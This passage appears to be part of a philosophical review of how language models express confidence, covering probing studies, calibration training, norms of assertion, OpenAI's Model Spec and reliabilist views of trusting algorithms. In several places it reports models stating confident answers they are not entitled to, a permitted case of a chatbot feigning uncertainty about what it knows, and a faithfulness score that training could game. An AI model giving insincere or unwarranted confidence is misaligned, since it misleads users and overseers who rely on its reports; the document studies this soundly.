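Other experiments suggest that stated confidence leaves out much of the information about accuracy in a model's activations. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. On new problems, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in its stated confidence.

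Each probe gives a weight to every activation, and these weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy direction and the confidence direction stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so this is roughly what we would expect if accuracy and confidence were unrelated. When Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of its predictive power.

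In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. On trivia questions, 97.7% of the model's stated confidences were at the top of the scale, and their AUROC was 0.554, barely above chance. A probe on the same model's activations reached 0.84.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models arithmetic problems that take two to four steps, replaced the model's answer at an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and let the model continue. In five set-ups with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, a probe distinguished problems with a planted error from those without one with an AUROC above 0.98. In ordinary use, the models never expressed doubt, except for one in reasoning mode, which hedged 1 to 2% of the time. When asked for a confidence score, the models nearly always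 chose one of the two ends of the scale, and answers with the lowest score were wrong about as often as answers with the highest.

The same probe was no better than chance at predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53), so the results don't show that the models knew their answers were wrong and failed to say so. The models solved only 23 to 31% of the clean problems, and the planted errors lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points, so a calibrated confidence would have started low and fallen only slightly. The two-valued ratings are uninformative, but ignoring the planted error is only a small part of the reason. Goel and colleagues say only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

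### Whether the number depends on the answer

A model's confidence can be informative about the question and still ignore the answer. P(IK), for example, gives the same score whether the answer is Sydney or Canberra. Seo, Lim and Kim (2026), cited by Miao and Ungar, used attention and gradient analysis to identify this "answer-independence" as a cause of overconfidence when models state their confidence as a number. They fine-tune models to base their confidence on the answer.

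This need not conflict with Gemma's rating collapsing when Kumaran and colleagues wiped out the answer, because that experiment shows only that the model needs some intelligible answer to be confident in. An AUROC of 0.71 across many questions could also come largely from the model telling easy questions from hard ones. A better test keeps the question fixed and swaps one real answer for another.

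Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, made such swaps in two models with 3 billion parameters. They replaced a model's wrong answers with correct ones and measured how strongly the model then favoured high numbers over low ones. This preference sometimes grew, sometimes hardly changed and sometimes fell sharply. So the number often depends on the answer, but a correct answer doesn't always raise it. Lower confidence in a correct answer can be rational. If a model's training has led it to treat Sydney as the capital of Australia, it should be less confident when the prompt attributes "Canberra" to it.

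Zhao and colleagues used the cases with a sharp fall to search for the responsible parts of the network. They found a circuit of 3,000 connections, out of more than 500,000, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing it eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference for high numbers. They describe the circuit as a source of inflated confidence, but given how they found it, it may also respond to whether the answer in the prompt matches the one the model would give.

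### How the number responds to evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, placed different kinds of evidence before questions and recorded the confidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated. Good evidence came from the original data sets. Irrelevant evidence belonged to another question, and conflicting evidence contradicted the good evidence. Coincidental evidence gave the right answer for bad reasons. For science questions it might be a guess or a vague memory, and for maths problems it was faulty working. The table gives average stated confidence and then the share of answers that were right.

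| Text supplied | GPT-3.5, science | GPT-3.5, maths | GPT-4o, science | GPT-4o, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.74 / 0.08 | 0.93 / 0.73 | 0.92 / 0.24 |
| Good | 0.94 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| Coincidental | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.84 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.83 / 0.54 |
| Irrelevant | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.77 / 0.07 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.89 / 0.20 |
| Conflicting | 0.83 / 0.57 | 0.93 / 0.02 | 0.88 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.17 |

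Good evidence raised confidence in every column, as it should. Irrelevant evidence usually lowered it, which Kim and colleagues count as a failure because, on Bayesian principles, irrelevant text should not change confidence. But GPT-3.5's confidence on science questions fell by 14 points, and so did its accuracy. Since the text made the model less reliable, a reliabilist would approve of the drop in confidence.

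Kim and colleagues also conclude that the models handle coincidental evidence badly. This is right about GPT-3.5 on maths, where faulty working raised its confidence to 0.99, but the other results look better. On science questions, neither model became more confident when told that somebody had guessed the answer, although the guess made both models' answers more accurate. An internalist should approve, since a guess is a poor reason. GPT-4o was less confident in its maths answers when given faulty working than when given no text, which suggests that its confidence depended on the quality of the reasoning.

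In a second experiment, all the texts contained the right answer but differed in how trustworthy they seemed. Stated confidence was higher when the text came from a reputable source than when it came from an anonymous post. Token probabilities did not differ consistently in this way. These are old models, and their stated confidence can match the evidence very poorly. In the worst case in the table, confidence was 0.93 when only 2% of answers were right. Still, their stated confidence depended on features of a text that a person would also treat as reasons.

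### What reasoning adds

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compares six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.084 and 0.68 for the ordinary version, and their accuracy was almost the same. On another set of factual questions, the reasoning version was 7 points less accurate but still had a better ECE and AUROC.

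When the researchers cut reasoning traces off at successive points and asked the model how confident it was, calibration improved gradually as the trace went on. In one trace about ancient Athens, the model's answer stayed "Cleisthenes", but its confidence rose when it recalled another fact about him, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles. Removing such explorations and second thoughts from the traces made calibration worse. Telling models to reason explicitly about their confidence helped only a little.

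Qwen3 provides the cleanest comparison because it can answer with or without a trace using the same weights. However, the paper's tables list the same figures for Qwen3 with a trace as for another model, QwQ, on every measure, so one set is probably a copying error. The overall pattern doesn't depend on those figures.

Two results seem to conflict with this. Miao and Ungar derived one direction by comparing a model's average activations at high and low confidence, and another by comparing them at high and low accuracy. When the prompt asked the model only to rate its chance of solving a problem, the cosine between the two directions was as high as 0.26. When the prompt asked it to rate and solve together, the cosine was as low as −0.63. They call this reasoning contamination. However, their joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they read the activations at the end of the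 prompt, before the model had written anything. The instruction to solve the problem must therefore have reversed the relation, since the model had not yet started solving it. In the experiments of Yoon and colleagues, the model gave its rating after reasoning and could draw on that reasoning.

In the other result, Goel and colleagues found that switching on reasoning in Qwen3-4B cut its accuracy on corrupted problems from 27.9% to 1.2%. Its accuracy on clean problems also fell by more than half. The model's responses averaged only about 90 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model, so the set-up may have caused both drops.

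*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) suggests asking a model how many of ten questions it could answer, without having it answer any, on the hypothesis that answering contaminates the estimate. Like P(IK), the resulting estimate is not based on the model's answers, however well calibrated it is.

### Size, prompt and timing

Timing also explains much of the apparent conflict between the study of Gemma's line break and the study of directions, and both could be right about the ratings they measured. Kumaran and colleagues asked the model to rate an answer that was already there, and found that the model had assessed it. For their main comparison, Miao and Ungar asked the model to rate a problem they had told it not to solve, so there was no answer to assess.

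Model size probably matters too. On trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.554 in Gemma 3 4B. But the larger model chose among ten labels in a separate step, while the smaller one gave a percentage directly after its answer. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.65 with the ten labels, so some of the gap may come from the prompt. These studies didn't vary size and prompt separately. All the experiments that altered activations used models with at most 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so their results may not carry over to those.

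Even within one model, what stated confidence depends on can vary with the task. Steering Gemma 3 27B just before an open-ended answer did not change its later confidence rating. With multiple-choice questions, the activations just before the answer carried information about the rating, presumably because the model had already read the options and could compare them.

### Training the number

If a model has internal information about whether its answer is right, training should be able to connect that information to its stated confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model that stated confidence p with 2p − p² if its answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. Since 2p − p² equals 1 − (1 − p)², this reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, so the model does best by stating its real chance of being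 right. Training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%.

Forecasting 0.358 for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.23, so the trained model's numbers do separate right answers from wrong ones. Guo and colleagues infer that training sharpened an existing structure, based on the activations where the model writes the number.

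Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how often it had been right in ten attempts at each question. AUROC on new questions rose from 0.554 to 0.774. When he shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC stayed at chance, so the gain came from the content of the targets. But the model almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Its accuracy also fell by 7.5 points. An earlier attempt had failed because a filter removed nearly all the examples with low confidence.

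Miao and Ungar instead used their accuracy probe to decide how far to steer the stated number on each question. On maths problems this cut the ECE of Mistral-7B from 0.351 to 0.033. Unlike a lookup table, the probe adds information about each question, but it reads the activations before the model answers, so the corrected number still does not depend on the answer. Steering the circuit that Zhao and colleagues found also reduced ECE, from 0.492 to 0.111 in one model. Lowering every stated number would achieve much of that reduction in a model that is nearly always overconfident.

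### A ground outside the trace

Gemma's confidence rating depended causally on an assessment of the answer, and that assessment separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. But the model wrote no reasoning trace, and the rating was the only sign of the assessment in its output, so readers couldn't find the basis for its confidence in the text.

A reliabilist can accept this, because on that view justification depends on how often answers are right when the model is in a given internal state, and a developer can count that. By the same standard, Gemma 3 4B's confidence is unjustified, because it is near the top of the scale whether the answer is right or wrong. On this view, training like that of Guo and colleagues can make a model's confidence better justified without adding any reasons to its traces.

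The experiments show where the model stores its assessment and that the assessment draws on the answer, but not which features of the question and answer it responds to. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. It might instead respond to how familiar the names are, in which case its confidence could be much less reliable for a new drug than for an old one.

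An access internalist has more trouble counting the model's confidence as justified. If a doctor asks why the model is 90% confident, it can't cite the state at the line break or reconsider that state in light of an objection. Someone like Feldman or Conee could compare the stored assessment to the feeling of confidence that accompanies Sally's memory of broccoli, and count it as a kind of evidence. As with strong recall, though, the assessment supports a particular number only if the model has information about its own track record, and these experiments didn't provide any.

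Reasoning models are a better case for the internalist, because some of what changes their confidence appears in the reasoning trace. In the trace about Athens, the stated confidence fell when Pericles came up, and a reader could see why. It is unclear how much of the stated confidence such passages account for. Yoon and colleagues showed that calibration is worse without them, but not that each doubt lowers the confidence by as much as it should.

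## What honesty requires of a stated confidence

Honesty might place three separate demands on a model that says it is 90% sure of a claim. Sincerity requires that the model really be 90% confident, calibration requires that nine in ten of the claims it makes with that stated confidence be true, and warrant requires that its evidence support a confidence of 0.9.

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) defines epistemic calibration in one place as agreement between a model's wording and its internal confidence, and in another as agreement between its wording and its actual correctness. The two are easy to confuse, but they are equivalent only if the internal confidence is itself calibrated.

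### Meeting one demand and failing the others

Suppose a model answers many questions about whether two drugs interact, and each prompt contains some evidence. The table shows three ways the model could meet only one of the demands.

| Demand met | Stated confidence | Internal confidence | Share true | Confidence the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Calibration | 0.5 | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 or 0.05 |
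| Warrant | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The sincere model resembles Halim. It reports its confidence accurately, but that confidence comes from something irrelevant, such as how familiar the drugs' names are. The calibrated model can tell which pairs of drugs interact but hides this by answering "50%" every time. Its answers match the actual rate because half of the pairs interact. The warranted model has read what look like official drug labels and states the confidence they support. Its internal confidence is lower because training has left it underconfident about everything, and the labels are forgeries that it could not detect.

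A reliabilist would dispute the last row. On this view, if only 40% of claims backed by such evidence are true, the evidence doesn't support a confidence of 0.9. A reliabilist treats warrant as a finer kind of calibration, measured across cases with the same grounds, while an internalist must require it separately.

A statement can also meet all three demands and still mislead people about its reasons. Suppose the prompt about the patient with the injured ankle includes a colleague's guess that the chance of a fracture is 63%. The model copies the guess, then writes out a calculation from the clinic's figures that happens to give the same number. Its internal confidence is 0.63, 63% of such patients have a fracture, and the figures support that number. The explanation is still false. If the doctor found out that the patient's main symptom was only twice as common with a fracture as without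 one, not four times, she would expect the model to lower its estimate to 46%, but it would still answer 63%. A bare number can't mislead in this way because it comes with no explanation.

### Norms of assertion

Philosophers have long debated what a speaker needs to assert something properly. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) restates Paul Grice's maxim of Quality as a rule to say only what you believe to be true and have adequate evidence for. The maxim requires both sincerity and warrant.

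Timothy Williamson defends a stricter norm, that one should assert only what one knows. One argument for this norm uses a lottery. Suppose you hold one of a million tickets, and the organisers have drawn the winner but not announced it. A friend who tells you "your ticket lost" seems to overstep, although she is almost certainly right. Williamson thinks she oversteps because she doesn't know that it lost. She could properly say that it almost certainly lost. If he is right, a model whose only basis for a claim that two drugs interact is its record of being right 99% of the time isn't entitled to state the claim flatly. It could still say that the probability is 99%, provided it knows that.

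Jennifer Lackey thinks you should assert something only if it is reasonable for you to believe it, and at least partly for that reason, but you don't need to know it. Her best-known example is Stella, a teacher whose religious faith keeps her from believing in evolution. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence for it is overwhelming and teaches her pupils that humans evolved. Lackey thinks this assertion is proper even though Stella doesn't believe it, so on Lackey's view an assertion doesn't have to be sincere.

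These norms were made for people, and if an AI system has no beliefs, some of them don't help us tell its good answers from its bad ones. In Grice's original wording, the sincerity half of the maxim only forbids saying what you believe to be false, so a system without beliefs could never break it. Most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it, so the same system would break the knowledge norm with every assertion.

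The demand for evidence carries over better. Lackey's norm requires that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts, whether or not she believes it. DeVilling goes further and assesses outputs without attributing any mental states to the model. If a shop's chatbot has no access to shipping data and tells a customer that her package will arrive in three to five business days, its assertion is unjustified. Lackey also requires that the evidence be part of why the speaker makes the assertion. This condition is harder to apply, because checking it would require the kind of experiment used to test whether a reasoning trace is faithful.

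We can still call an AI system's stated confidence sincere if we define sincerity functionally, as a match between the statement and whatever internal state plays the role of a degree of belief.

### Calibrated confidence in flat assertions

DeVilling gives an example in which a model is calibrated but its wording is not sincere. The model answers 100 trivia questions. It is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right, so its confidence in those 50 is perfectly calibrated. But it writes every answer as "The answer is X", without any hedge. Someone who trusts all 50 answers will be wrong 15 times, with no warning.

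This model is calibrated on these questions if we use its internal confidence of 0.7 (ECE of 0), but not if we treat an unhedged answer as a stated confidence of 1 (ECE of 0.3). Under Williamson's norm, all 50 assertions are probably improper, including the 35 true ones, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right falls short of knowledge.

The flat wording matters because people act on it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites experiments in which people relied on plain answers even more than on answers with a phrase expressing strong confidence. DeVilling blames the wording on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. If people prefer confident answers, the model learns to sound confident. This explanation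 is plausible, but DeVilling offers no new experiment to support it.

DeVilling's general principle is that the force of an assertion should match the evidence for it. But the remedy offered for the trivia case matches the wording to the model's confidence instead. The model should answer directly when its confidence is above 90%, add a qualification between 60% and 80%, and put its doubt first below 60%. If the shop's chatbot were 95% confident about the package for no good reason, following this remedy would violate the principle, because the chatbot would answer directly without the evidence to support it.

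### Measuring sincerity

Faithful calibration is agreement between how confident a model sounds and how confident it is internally, whether or not either matches the facts. It is the measurable counterpart of sincerity. For each step of a reasoning trace, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compute

F = 1 − |D − C|

Here D is how decisive the wording is, from 0 to 1, and C is an estimate of the model's internal confidence in the step. Another language model assigns D, guided by examples of how people interpret such wording. DeVilling's flat answers, with D = 1 and C = 0.7, would score 0.7. A hedge that readers take to mean 70% would score 1.

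A model might fail this test only because it uses words differently from people. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (May 2026) therefore asked whether models at least use words like "perhaps" consistently by their own standards. They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this share over all the sentences in which the model used a given phrase.

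Liu and Cohan used these averages to predict GPT-5's confidence in new sentences. The predictions were off by 0.11 for sentences from the same set of questions and by 0.26 for sentences from other sets. The error was larger across sets for all 13 models, though for Gemini 3.1 Pro it rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. Part of this increase may reflect difficulty, since a model is likely to be less confident on a hard set whatever words it uses.

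The phrases also had similar averages, although the models' confidence in individual sentences ranged over nearly the whole scale. Liu and Cohan ranked the phrases on different sets, counting the absence of any hedge as a phrase. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between these rankings was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when they left out unhedged sentences. It fell for most other models too. So a reader can learn something from whether such a model hedges, but usually not much from which hedge it chooses.

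In a June 2026 study, Gani and colleagues tested seven models on five sets of questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects. They estimated the models' internal confidence in three ways. DeepConf uses only the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. RCC combines token probabilities with the model's hidden states and carries confidence over from earlier steps. The third method has the model continue from the start of a step ten times and counts how many continuations are consistent with the original step.

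The table gives averages for two of the models. The score is a version of F that gives equal weight to each part of the internal confidence range the model uses. Average decisiveness was 0.72 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 0.63 for QwQ-32B.

| Method | R1-8B, confidence | R1-8B, score | QwQ-32B, confidence | QwQ-32B, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCC | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| DeepConf | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
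| Resampling | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

R1-8B is more confident than QwQ-32B when measured with DeepConf, but less confident when measured with the other two methods. Which model is more faithful also depends on the method. Across traces, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with resampling.

Some of this disagreement comes from the scale. F subtracts one number from another, which makes sense only if both are on the same scale. A DeepConf score isn't naturally a probability, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1, which turns a raw score of 6 into a confidence of 0.75. Dividing by 10 would have given 0.6 and changed F, even with the same model.

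The scores are also less impressive than they look. Suppose a model's internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and it always uses the same wording, with a decisiveness of 0.5. Its average F is 0.75, although its wording carries no information about its confidence. The problem is similar to that of the flat forecast, which has a perfect ECE and no resolution. Here too, researchers should report the correlation between decisiveness and confidence as well as the gap between them.

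Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, this training lowered the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B's wording from 0.80 to 0.46, while the model's RCC confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89 and its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.53. They conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making them less confident.

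This conclusion may be too strong, because for this comparison they report only RCC and DeepConf, which both depend on token probabilities. A model can be nearly certain to write "Wait, maybe it was Pericles" and still be quite unsure that it was Pericles. The sentence would then have a high C and a low D, and count as unfaithful, even though the model really was unsure. It is also debatable whether a model asserts anything to a user in the middle of its trace. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models are better calibrated, but they measured the confidence models state after reasoning, so the two results are compatible.

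D is uncertain too, because different readers interpret the same words differently. Rathi and colleagues had bilingual people decide whether to rely on a model's answer or look it up. The same people were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than its translation in English, perhaps because hedges are so common in Japanese. A phrase with the right decisiveness for one reader can therefore be too strong for another.

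### Written standards for models

*Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal by Owain Evans and colleagues, distinguishes honesty, which means saying what one believes, from truthfulness, which means not saying what is false. Its main proposal is that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard doesn't require proof of intention, so it applies whether or not the system has beliefs. The paper ​treats calibration as part of truthfulness in a broader sense. It considers honesty alone insufficient, because a system with convenient false beliefs could report them sincerely and still mislead people.

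OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version contains a rule against lying and a guideline on expressing uncertainty, which together include all three demands.

OpenAI's rule against lying requires sincerity. OpenAI wants the model to be "forthright with the user about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", but a developer can override this default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer doesn't want customers to know that its chatbot, Fred, runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved answer begins "I'm not sure", even though the developer has told Fred the answer. OpenAI therefore allows the model to express uncertainty insincerely in this case.

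OpenAI's guideline on uncertainty ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking depends only on how an answer is worded and whether it is true, so it is closest to a demand for calibration. But it doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 3, 2, 0, −2 and −6 points. The model should then answer flatly when its chance of being right is above 80%, hedge between 50% and 80%, and decline below 50%. If a confident wrong answer loses only 2.5 points, the ranking is the same, but hedging is never the best choice, and the model should answer flatly whenever its chance of being right is above about 45%. OpenAI adds that the ranking is no reason to avoid expressing uncertainty, and that a model should express it whenever this would or should affect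 what the user does.

OpenAI also tells its models not to use percentages unless someone asks for them. That may make conversation more natural, but it makes calibration harder to check. An evaluator has to decide what number "I think" stands for, and Liu and Cohan's results suggest that this number changes from task to task.

OpenAI's demand for warrant appears mainly in examples. In one, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI counts it as a violation to reply that it looks like ibuprofen, even if the pill is ibuprofen. This is stricter than the standard of Evans and colleagues, which covers only false statements and so would allow a lucky guess. In another example, a user asks why a company made a takeover bid. The approved answer attributes one explanation to reports, presents another as a possibility, and adds that neither company has confirmed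 anything.

A model can satisfy both the ranking and the advice on wording even if the reasons it states are not the ones it used. The copied 63% in the ankle example would satisfy both.

### Whether to demand warrant

One could argue that developers should demand only what they can measure. Warrant has no agreed measure. DeVilling proposes dividing the force of a model's assertions by the strength of the evidence for them, with a ratio well above 1 indicating overconfidence, but concedes that the strength of the evidence is hard to measure. A statement's fit with the training text isn't evidence that it is true, and counting citations may reward adding unnecessary ones. A developer who trained a model on either of these might get answers that only look well supported.

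This argument also counts against sincerity, since the available estimates of internal confidence disagree so much. Rewarding a model for a high faithfulness score (F) would carry a further risk, because the score improves as much when the internal confidence moves towards the wording as when the wording moves towards the internal confidence. Gani and colleagues found something similar when they compared the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with R1-8B, which DeepSeek made by training the same base model on a larger model's traces. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, R1-8B sounded more confident than Qwen3-8B but had lower DeepConf confidence. Its faithfulness score was higher, at 0.79 compared with 0.55, but a user would be unlikely to call its wording more honest, since it answered only about 6% of the questions correctly.

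Measurability can't be the only test of what honesty requires, because it would leave only the demand for calibration, and only on questions with known answers. A calibrated confidence can still mislead. The shop's chatbot might be right about 90% of packages because most arrive within five days. If it told each customer that it was 90% sure, it would be calibrated, but a customer would reasonably assume that it had looked up her order.

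Warrant of this kind is easy to check. An evaluator can see from the prompt and the search record whether the system had the tracking data, a legible label or a clock, without measuring anything inside the model. If the prompt contains all the relevant frequencies, she can also work out what level of confidence the evidence supports. It therefore seems reasonable to require warrant wherever an answer depends on information that the system would need to look up or be given.

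It is much harder to say how much evidence a model has for an answer it recalls from training. For such answers, developers can demand that the model be calibrated on groups of similar questions and that its wording not suggest a check it never made. "I recall that these drugs interact, but I haven't looked it up" meets the second demand and gives the user a reason to look it up herself.

Sincerity and calibration can also conflict. If a developer's lookup table turns a model's 95% into 70%, the printed figure is more useful to the user, but it isn't how confident the model is. The conflict disappears if the program prints "answers like this are right about 70% of the time", since that describes the record of past answers rather than the model's own confidence.

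## What an overseer should check, the record or the reasons

A program that prints "answers like this are right about 70% of the time" gives its user a reason for confidence that the model itself may lack. The user's justification matters most when she is an overseer, meaning anyone who must decide whether to rely on a system's output or let the system act on it, such as a doctor, a developer or a safety inspector. She can check how often the system has been right or the reasons it gives for a particular answer, but she rarely has time to check both thoroughly.

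### Believing what nobody can follow

In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether its result is right. The same program can therefore be more opaque to a doctor than to the engineer who wrote it.

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, explains that Humphreys was contrasting computations with mathematical proofs. A mathematician can check that every step that matters in a proof is sound, but nobody can do this for a large computation. Humphreys thought that people could in principle examine a computation if it ran slowly enough. But speed is the reason for using computers, so he concluded that we must stop insisting on transparency in computational science.

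Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed an alternative in 2018 called computational reliabilism. In the version Durán gives in *Beyond transparency* (2025), a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time. Durán treats reliability as a propensity, so it depends on how the algorithm would perform over an appropriate range of cases, not only on how it has performed so far.

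Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán lists three types of evidence for it, which he calls reliability indicators. They are technical performance, such as how well predictions match data from earlier patients; whether the algorithm builds in sound scientific concepts and theories; and what happens when other researchers test and dispute its outputs. His main example of a good system is BenevolentAI, which searched biomedical papers and data early in the Covid-19 pandemic and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment. The system drew on accepted knowledge of how drugs act on cells. Other doctors then objected that baricitinib might weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and further laboratory tests supported the original proposal. A doctor could weigh all this evidence without following the steps the system took to reach its proposal.

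Durán contrasts this with the transparency view, on which a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown her how the algorithm reached it and she has reason to think the explanation is accurate. For example, a program called LIME might explain another program's diagnosis of flu by listing "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for it and "no fatigue" as evidence against. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that the explaining program is usually opaque too. A doctor who sees an appealing heatmap may believe she understands the diagnosis, but she has no reason yet to think the heatmap is accurate. If she asks for an explanation of the heatmap, the same problem arises.

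This objection seems too strong, because someone who doesn't know how an explanation was made can still test it. If "headache" counted towards the diagnosis, deleting it from the patient's history should lower the system's estimate of the probability of flu. But the objection holds for explanations that nobody has tested.

Durán's example of a bad system is a problem for his own view. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces, and reported an AUROC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, though AUROC measures how well it ranked the photographs, not the share it classified correctly. He denies that anyone is justified in believing its outputs, because no accepted theory connects crime with the distance between someone's eyes. That verdict is surely correct,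 but his definition would count the outputs as justified if they really were true 95% of the time.

A reliabilist can reach the same verdict by denying that the network would be right so often in use. About 40% of the photographs showed criminals. Suppose the network classifies 95% of each group correctly, and the police use it on 10,000 people, of whom only 100 are criminals. It will flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people, so 84% of those it flags will be innocent. The missing theory is a further reason to doubt that the result would carry over to new faces. An overseer who takes this into account is already relying on reasons, although they concern the method and not any one photograph.

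### The internalist's complaint

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) accepts that knowledge requires reliable sources but argues that the best kind, reflective knowledge, also requires understanding why a claim is true. Because her textbook is reliable, a student can believe that some infinities are larger than others. On Hila's view, though, she can't justify the claim unless she understands the proof.

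Nobody can meet this standard for everything she believes. A commuter crossing a bridge relies on engineers, who in turn rely on equations that they may never have derived. Hila thinks this division of labour works as long as people examine the reasons within their own field and keep checking whether their sources in other fields are trustworthy. Language models threaten it in the following way:

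1. Models pass on results that people have already reasoned through, without access to the reasons.
2. If the models are reliable, people have less incentive to learn the reasons themselves.
3. Fewer people will then be able to find errors or produce new knowledge for the models to pass on.

The first step is out of date, because AI systems now prove theorems that nobody had proved before. The second step doesn't depend on the first. A hospital might rely on a model's excellent record for ten years and then find that none of its doctors can tell when the model starts to go wrong. This is a good argument for having some people examine reasons even while the record is good, but it concerns the health of the institution and doesn't show that a doctor who relies on the record today is unjustified.

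### "Door, 100%"

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, want to repair computational reliabilism rather than replace it. They describe a rescue robot from the German research project KIARA, which a police officer might steer through a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot labels the objects it detects, and its screen might show "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer could easily conclude that the object is a door beyond reasonable doubt, while someone who knows the system's limitations would be more cautious. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability is a property of the person and the machine together.

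Suppose the robot labels something "door, 100%" a hundred times and is right 90 times. Twelve of these labels involve reflective surfaces, and eight of the twelve are wrong. An officer who believes every label will be right 90% of the time. An officer who has learned to distrust reflections will believe only the other 88 labels, of which 86 (98%) are right. A test of the robot alone would miss this difference, so an inspector has to test trained officers using the robot.

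Schmidt and Blatt also criticize Durán and Formanek for not discussing how reliable a process has to be, which they argue depends on the stakes. If you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays, you may seem to know on Friday that it will be open tomorrow if a mistake would mean only a small fine, but not if a mistake would be disastrous. Some philosophers reply that the stakes affect only what you should do, not what you know or are justified in believing. This dispute makes little difference to an overseer, because she has to act either way. She can use the rule that a belief is worth having only if its probability exceeds W/(R + W), where R is how good a true belief would be and W is how bad a false one would be. By this rule, she needs more than 90% reliability when a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, and more than 99.9% when it is 999 times as bad.

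High reliability thresholds require long records. If a system has made no errors in n independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is at least 99% reliable therefore takes about 300 cases without an error, and showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000.

Humphreys later raised a related objection to reliabilism, arguing that one egregious error can be reason enough to withdraw trust in an algorithm, even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after take-off. Its guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the space the software reserved for it. Durán answers that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and that formal verification of the reused software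 would have found the fault. This is convincing, but formal verification means looking inside the software and checking whether the reasons it worked on the old rocket also held for the new one, which more successful flights of Ariane 4 would not have shown.

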